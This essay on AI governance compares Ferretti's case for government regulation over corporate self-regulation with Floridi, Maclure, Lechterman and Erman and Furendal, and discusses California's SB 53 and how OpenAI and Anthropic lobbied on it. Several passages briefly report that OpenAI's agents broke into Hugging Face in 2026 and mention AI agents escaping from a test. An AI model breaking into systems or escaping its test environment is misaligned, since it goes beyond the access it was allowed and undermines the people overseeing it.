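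In the last case, the government does not want a law, perhaps because it uses the same software to find union organisers. Ferretti would first have the company try to improve the government's legitimacy. A software vendor could probably do little beyond supporting independent courts or journalists, and even this may endanger its local staff. Self-regulation then becomes permissible. The company could drop the features that reveal who talks to whom, write limits into its contracts and cut off customers who break them.

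A company that knows its product helps the police arrest organisers is obliged, not merely permitted, to stop supplying it, because otherwise it would be taking part in the wrong. The organisers may be no safer if a less scrupulous competitor takes the contract, which is a good argument for binding law where it is achievable but does not excuse making the sale.

### Corporate influence and California's SB 53

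Telling companies to help write the law creates a risk that they will shape it to benefit themselves. They can leave out damaging facts when they explain their technology to legislators, or suggest wording that contains a loophole. The people who know most about a new AI system are usually the people who sell it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a good test case because two leading developers took public positions on it or on the rules it was about to create.

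In August 2024 OpenAI opposed an earlier California AI safety bill in a letter headed *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), but said it supported federal regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, then asked a group of academics and industry experts for recommendations. SB 53 reflects their findings, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025).

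The law requires AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as AI helping someone make a biological weapon. They must report certain serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They can be fined for breaking the commitments in their frameworks. Anthropic published its compliance plan in December 2025. Wu (2025), in *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*, quotes the company's view that under the law such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later".

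In Ferretti's terms, this does more for stable compliance than for democratic legitimacy. California can punish a company for breaking its promises, but the company still writes most of them. A press release from the California State Senate described the bill as codifying voluntary commitments that developers had already made. Self-regulation therefore gave lawmakers a workable starting point, a benefit Ferretti's ranking barely accounts for, but it also meant that the industry had largely chosen that starting point.

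About six weeks before the signing, OpenAI sent Newsom a different proposal, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), which never mentions SB 53 by name. In it, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked California to treat a developer as compliant with the state's requirements if it had signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice, or had made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI was asking the state to accept steps it had already taken or promised. It had announced the week before that it would sign the European code, and it had already committed to working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

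The letter contains some serious arguments. Lehane pointed out that national bodies can run tests that need sensitive information and security expertise that a state doesn't have. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that differing state rules could slow innovation without improving safety, and asked that small developers be spared burdens designed for large ones. Under the proposal, a company that signed no agreement would still have had to follow California's rules. But a company that did sign would have been bound by an agreement California had not written, instead of by duties California could enforce.

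Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. It preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws, but argued that AI would advance before Washington reached agreement. It said the bill would formalise practices that it and many competitors already followed, and that without such a law, competition could give companies growing incentives to cut back on safety and disclosure.

Anthropic also wanted the state to go further. The bill covered models whose training computation passed a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the company warned that this might miss some powerful ones. It asked for more detailed disclosure of safety tests, and for regulators to have the power to update the rules.

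By Ferretti's criteria, Anthropic's endorsement fairly clearly counts as help. Anthropic supported a binding law for large developers and told lawmakers where it might fall short. OpenAI's letter is mixed. Information about overlapping rules is useful to a legislature, but the letter's main request would have made a binding state law matter less to OpenAI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53.

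Anthropic may still have been acting in its own interests. In the earlier example of two firms, a firm that adopts a safeguard alone loses 1. If a law then forces its rival to adopt the safeguard too, that loss becomes a profit of 1. So a company that already pays for safety can gain from a legal requirement even if it cares only about money. OpenAI has also supported bills close to its own practice. In *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), a letter backing a California bill on children and companion chatbots, it wrote that the bill built on measures it had long advanced through its products. Self-interest is therefore a poor test of whether a company is helping. Better tests are what the company wants the law to contain and whether it would have to change anything itself.

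OpenAI's position changed in August 2026, a month after its models had broken into Hugging Face. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, along with stronger cybersecurity. OpenAI had learned at first hand that a model can do damage before its release, which is the kind of information Ferretti wants companies to share. But OpenAI was already paying for such safeguards, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a law would make its competitors pay too. Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, said that the expense could become a "moat" against newer companies, though he thought the protections might still be necessary.

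Two of Heath's prohibitions conflict here. A company should not create barriers to new competitors or oppose regulation that corrects a market failure, but a monitoring rule might correct a market failure and also create such barriers. The revenue threshold in SB 53 reduces the conflict because a start-up earning $5 million a year is exempt. The conflict would return if California lowered the threshold, or if a company just above it had to spend as much on monitoring as OpenAI does.

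Ferretti's ranking does not settle which government a company should help when California and Washington disagree. OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted federal rules in 2025, but only Anthropic treated their absence as a reason to support a state law in the meantime. Anthropic's position seems to fit Ferretti's own standards better, since he wants binding law adopted quickly. The ranking also does not oblige a company to support every bill. The duty is to help build adequate regulation, and honestly opposing a bad bill can do that, although any company that dislikes a bill can claim to be helping in this way.

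It would be reasonable to hold companies that take part in lawmaking to the publicity and accountability that Ferretti expects of governments. OpenAI and Anthropic published their positions in 2025, so anyone in California could compare them and see what each company stood to gain. The public can't do this when a company presents its position in a private meeting in the governor's office.

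## Company principles, binding law and institutional reform since 2021

In December 2021 the philosopher Luciano Floridi wrote in *From self-regulation to legal compliance* that "the era of self-regulation as a default and main option is over." He was writing partly about his own disappointment. He had sat on Google's short-lived AI ethics council, on an earlier Google council about the "right to be forgotten", and on the expert group behind the European guidelines.

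Floridi had once favoured self-regulation as a first step, with law to follow. In *The End of an Era*, a longer version of the same piece, Floridi (2021) explains that this had seemed reasonable because companies could act faster than legislatures and try out solutions that lawmakers might later adopt. But even then he had doubts about particular cases. Facebook wanted codes of conduct instead of legislation, for instance to keep children under 13 off its platform, and Floridi objected that this shifted legal responsibility onto parents. If a child buys alcohol in an English shop, the parents may get a reprimand, but the shop is in legal trouble.

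By 2021 Ferretti thought self-regulation had failed. Companies had written hundreds of codes and statements, but little had changed, and he blamed their top-level strategy rather than a lack of resources.

Floridi and Ferretti reached similar conclusions that year for different reasons. Floridi based his on companies' track record, so he would have some reason to reconsider if they started keeping their promises. Ferretti would have less reason to do so, because his argument from legitimacy applies even to companies that keep their promises.

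Floridi and Ferretti also differ on what ethics is for once the law is in place. Floridi defends what he calls soft ethics, doing more than an acceptable law requires, such as paying employees above the legal minimum. His model is Adriano Olivetti, the Italian industrialist who ran his company this way. Ferretti is more interested in what companies do before a good law exists.

### Law and voluntary principles by 2026

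Floridi expected legal compliance to replace voluntary ethics soon. He counted on Europe's Digital Markets Act, Digital Services Act and AI Act, and on a "Brussels effect", in which companies and governments elsewhere end up following European rules.

Ferretti was right that legislation was coming. The European Union passed the AI Act, and California and Illinois have put binding duties on large developers. But governments in Europe, the United States and China have also come under pressure to loosen their rules for the sake of innovation. Legislation also does not eliminate self-regulation. California's SB 53, for example, leaves companies to write most of the commitments it enforces.

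The United Kingdom fits Floridi's prediction less well. In November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office said Andy Burnham wanted nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, risk disclosure, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated such principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

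There is a case for negotiating internationally before legislating at home. A British law cannot bind a developer that keeps its models out of Britain, and if several large countries agreed on the same rules, no developer could escape them by moving. But British firms and the public have to wait for a negotiation that may produce nothing enforceable. In Ferretti's terms, Britain has a legitimate government that could legislate and has chosen to negotiate first. A company following his ranking could not treat that choice as proof that the first-best strategy is impossible. It should keep supporting a domestic bill and give Parliament the information needed to draft one.

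Floridi has since turned to international principles. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, he argues that international AI governance has too many declarations and advisory bodies with no binding authority or clear hierarchy among them. He compares their repeated urgent warnings to crying wolf. If he is right, voluntary principles have outlasted their supposed end by moving from companies to international bodies. Another compact would help only if others could tell when its signatories had broken their commitments.

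### Ferretti's 2024 article on value alignment

Ferretti's own next step was to question how much anyone can achieve by changing AI systems. Value alignment is the attempt to make such systems behave in accordance with human or social values. A developer might train a chatbot to refuse requests for help with fraud, or adjust a hiring tool so that it stops favouring men. Ferretti (2024), in *Value alignment without institutional change cannot prevent the societal risks*, supports this work but argues that it leaves out half of the problem. The article appeared in the *LSE Public Policy Review*, and its argument has roughly these steps:

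1. A society's basic structure, in Rawls's sense, strongly influences what a new technology does to the people who live there.
2. So the same technology will have different effects in societies with different basic structures.
3. In many cases AI creates no new problem. It reveals and amplifies a weakness that the institutions already had.
4. In those cases, aligning the AI system leaves the weakness in place.
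5. So in those cases value alignment alone cannot mitigate the risk, and the institutions have to change too, sometimes including ones that seem to have nothing to do with AI.

In a hypothetical case, two countries use the same AI system to decide a million disability benefit claims, and it wrongly refuses 20,000 of them (2%). All the refused claimants appeal and win. Tribunals decide an appeal within a month in the first country but take a year in the second, where they are short of judges.

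| | First country (appeals take 1 month) | Second country (appeals take 12 months) |
|---|---|---|
| **2% wrongly refused** | 20,000 months of lost benefit | 240,000 |
| **1% wrongly refused** | 10,000 | 120,000 |

If the developer halves the error rate, claimants in the second country still go without 120,000 months of benefit, six times as much as claimants in the first country lost with the worse software. The second country would do far better to hire judges, which would cut its loss to 20,000 months without any change to the AI system. Slow tribunals were already hurting people before the system arrived, because human officials also made mistakes. If the system makes it cheap to review everybody's benefits every year, many more mistakes will reach the same few judges.

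The table also shows why Ferretti presents the institutional approach as a complement to alignment. A country that fixes both its software and its tribunals loses only 10,000 months. He concludes that alignment alone is not enough, and few people who work on alignment would disagree. The disagreement is about priorities. A government with one budget has to choose between better software and more judges. Ferretti's argument is a reason to consider judges, but the government can only decide which to fund first by using the numbers.

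Some recent work on alignment has moved in a similar direction. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that an AI system perfectly aligned with the organisation running it can still do harm if that organisation's goals conflict with other people's. For example, a ministry that wants to refuse valid claims will refuse more of them if its AI system does what it is told. The paper proposes aligning AI systems and institutions at the same time, using richer descriptions of people's values than a ranking of their preferences.

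LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats alignment itself as a question of governance, which involves asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve this. He uses the economic model of a principal who delegates a task to an agent. Misalignment can come from objectives, information or principals. In the benefits example, the ministry may have told the system to save money when it should have told it to find eligible people. The system may lack a claimant's medical records. Or it may serve the ministry when claimants should also have had a say.

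This complicates Ferretti's contrast between alignment and institutional change. He is almost obviously right that alignment can't prevent societal risks if it only means that a system does what its operator wants. But alignment could also mean that a system serves the right people on fair terms. Somebody would have to decide who those people are and what is fair, and a society needs decent institutions to do that. Part of the institutional reform Ferretti wants would then be part of alignment. His practical advice would hardly change, but the two approaches would be much less distinct than his title suggests.

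### From AI law to other institutions

In 2021 Ferretti wanted governments to regulate AI. By 2024 he was arguing that a good AI law may not be enough if the surrounding institutions are weak. For example, a country where people get health insurance through their jobs may need to change how it pays for health care, which AI laws don't normally cover, before it can automate offices without leaving sick people uninsured.

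The wider claim extends Ferretti's earlier work. In his 2020 article on platforms, he had already considered taxation, retraining and social protection as responses to a new technology. In the 2024 article, he applies that approach to AI in general and contrasts it with the hope of solving social problems by building better systems, a rival view that barely featured in his earlier work.

An AI company can tell lawmakers useful things about its own products, but it has no special knowledge of tribunals or health insurance. If its duty to help governments now covers every institution that affects what its products do, it could justify lobbying on almost anything, with the same risks of corporate influence that already arise over AI bills. A narrower duty seems better, under which the company that sells the benefits system would tell the government how many refusals the tribunals overturn and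 how long claimants wait, and leave the choice of remedy to the legislature.

A developer whose software makes too many mistakes could also misuse the argument by blaming the tribunals. Ferretti's argument doesn't excuse this, because a weak institution is also a reason to be more careful. An error rate that is tolerable in a country with faster appeals may be intolerable in one with slower appeals, and a developer that knows about the delays should probably not sell the same system there until it makes fewer mistakes.

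### Risks the 2024 argument does not cover

Ferretti says that AI amplifies existing weaknesses "in many cases", which allows for exceptions. OpenAI's agents did not exploit unfair taxes or slow courts when they broke into Hugging Face in 2026, and a country with excellent schools and a generous welfare state would have been exposed to the same attack. This kind of risk depends much more on whether developers can control their systems and whether someone with legal powers checks that they can.

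Weak oversight of AI companies is in one sense an institutional vulnerability too, as a defender of the thesis could point out. But counting it as one makes the thesis too easy to defend, since after any disaster someone can describe a rule or an agency that would have prevented it. A fairer criterion is whether the weakness was already hurting people, or plainly about to, before AI came along. Slow tribunals meet this criterion, but the absence of rules for AI agents that escape from a test does not, because such rules would have had nothing to govern.

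*Sociopolitical Risks of AI* distinguishes failures that a developer can fix in the model from harms that arise because very many people use such models at once. AI changes how easy it is to take part in politics and persuade others, which can stop institutions from working properly. For example, a planning department that invites written comments on a new road might once have received 300 letters, when officials could take a long letter as a sign that the writer cared. Now it might receive 40,000 long, polite and accurate letters, many of them drafted in seconds. No single letter is a failure of alignment, but the old procedure worked only because writing took effort, which hardly anyone noticed until AI made it easy.

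Ferretti's approach handles this case well. The department could pick a panel of residents by lot or hold hearings in person, without waiting for developers to make their chatbots less helpful.

The slow pace of institutional reform is a harder problem for Ferretti. Rebuilding a court system or a health service can take a decade, while a developer can change a model in weeks. Where reform is slow, alignment may be people's only protection for years, even if it doesn't fix the underlying institutional problem. Domestic reform also does little against harm from abroad, such as a cyberattack launched from a country with poor institutions.

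### Binding law and ethics inside organisations

Jocelyn Maclure and Alexis Morin-Martel also call their approach to AI ethics "institutionalist", but they apply the word to organisations as well as governments. In *AI Ethics' Institutional Turn*, they want organisations to build ethics into how they make decisions, and they want binding law to make this effective. They reject the common views that AI ethics should mainly teach good principles to engineers and managers, and that it can only ever be ethics washing. An engineer who has taken an ethics course can still lose an argument with the sales department, but she is in a stronger position if the company requires a review before releasing a product, and stronger still if the law requires that review.

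They argue that law is needed because it motivates organisations, which is close to Ferretti's argument about stable compliance, and because it helps to settle what vague principles mean. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A perfectly accurate AI tool would shortlist those 60 men and 40 women. If fairness means equal accuracy, the tool is fair. If it means equal shares, the employer might shortlist 50 of each, which leaves out 10 qualified men and lets in 10 unqualified women. The meaning of the word "fairness" doesn't settle which definition to use. The qualifications may themselves reflect earlier discrimination, and people disagree about who should make up for that.

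Ferretti would agree, and would add that the choice should be made democratically because it is controversial. He ranks self-regulation within companies second to government regulation, whereas Maclure and Morin-Martel hold that ethical procedures and binding rules depend on each other. For example, a law that requires fair shortlists achieves little in a company where nobody has the job of checking the shortlists or the authority to block them.

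Ferretti could reply that internal checks are how a company obeys a good law, so they don't challenge the law's priority. That works once the law exists, but before then, a company that builds a review process is doing what Ferretti calls second-best, even though lawmakers may later build on its work, as they did with SB 53. Maclure and Morin-Martel think AI ethics can contribute meaningfully to new legislation, and Floridi likewise credits the European expert group with supplying the ethical framework for the AI Act. Ferretti's ranking would be more convincing if it treated such preparation as part of the first-best strategy.

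### Whether AI belongs to the basic structure

Ted Lechterman raises a more basic problem in *AI Governance and the Institutional Division of Labor*. He notes that philosophers worked out the division of moral labour long before AI was widespread, and he thinks it needs "at best, a major upgrade, and at worst, a new operating system". Some writers now want principles of justice to apply directly to AI models or to the people who build them, which would require a large model to promote equality or take in public opinion during its training. On the traditional view, technology as such cannot belong to the basic structure. Justice applies to it only through the institutions that use or regulate it, and a company that tries to make its model promote justice might even be privatising a public responsibility.

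Whether an AI model belongs to what Rawls called the basic structure depends on why he singled that structure out. One reason was that institutions shape people's whole lives. If that is enough, a model that a billion people use for schoolwork, medical questions and job applications could reasonably be included. But Rawls also described the basic structure as a system of institutions that assigns rights and duties, which a chatbot doesn't do, however much it influences its users. A government's benefits system comes closer, but the ministry and the law behind it are already part of the basic structure.

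*Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems* (Westerstrand, 2025) also uses Rawls's concept but puts more weight on the first consideration. Westerstrand concludes that regulation alone is not enough, because digital systems have such profound effects and their providers have so much power. This challenges Ferretti's 2021 position more than his 2024 one, since by 2024 he too was asking for more than regulation of the technology.

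Ferretti could accept that AI belongs to the basic structure and still keep most of his view. Rawls included the family in that structure, but he wanted the law to set fair terms within which families could run their own lives. He didn't want parents to divide pocket money according to the difference principle. By analogy, a society could treat AI as a matter of basic justice without requiring every model to promote equality.

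Suppose two people ask a chatbot for help applying for the same job, and one is much poorer. The difference principle, if applied directly to the model, might favour writing a better letter for the poorer applicant. Most people would find this alarming, especially if the company did it secretly. Ferretti's approach points to a public remedy that voters can see and change, such as free access to a good model through libraries or job centres.

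The reply is weaker if governments come to depend on a few models. A government that runs its benefits, schools and courts on one company's model may be unable to replace it, and the developer's choices would then work rather like public rules. Ferretti's division of labour needs a government that can correct what companies do, so a dependent government would first have to recover some control, for instance by regaining the ability to switch suppliers.

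### Democratic control across borders

Ferretti bases his case for government regulation on democratic legitimacy, which is harder to secure when a model built in one country affects people in many others. Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political scientists at Stockholm University, have worked on this problem since 2022 and share his view that companies can't provide this legitimacy. They argue in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* that multinational companies may strengthen accountability and transparency but currently lack the right kind of authority to make global governance democratic. For example, a company can help its critics by publishing its safety tests in many languages, but it still decides what the model will do.

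They also anticipated part of Ferretti's 2024 argument. They hold that justice requires a range of basic institutions to help govern AI, in addition to rules for the technology, and that fairness covers how AI's benefits and burdens are distributed as well as how a system treats each individual.

Erman and Furendal's main question for Ferretti is whose democracy counts. In *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (2026), they complain that the global discussion has emphasised ethical principles and largely neglected political legitimacy. They ask what should come under legitimate control, who should have a say, and how such governance could come about. In *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they add that the answers depend on why we value democracy.

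Suppose a company trains a model in California and sells it in Kenya. If democracy matters because people should have a say in whatever seriously affects them, Kenyans have a claim to influence the rules for training the model, although they have no vote in California. But if democracy matters because people should help make the laws that bind them, each country can decide for itself, and Kenya's parliament can regulate how people use the model there.

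Ferretti's argument fits the second answer more easily, since national governments already have elections and courts. He could say that each state should regulate AI within its borders and that companies should help every state, including those with few technical staff. This would deal with a hiring tool or a benefits system, but it would do much less about a dangerous capability that the developer creates before anyone in Kenya has used the model. If Kenya demands changes that a large American company dislikes, the company may also leave the Kenyan market.

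For such cases, his first-best strategy has to include helping to build international institutions. His arguments about compliance and efficiency support creating them, but he cannot assume they will have a national government's powers. The proposed Manchester Compact would face the same difficulty. Its independent checks would need inspectors whom developers could not turn away, and governments would have to agree in advance on what happens to a company that fails them.
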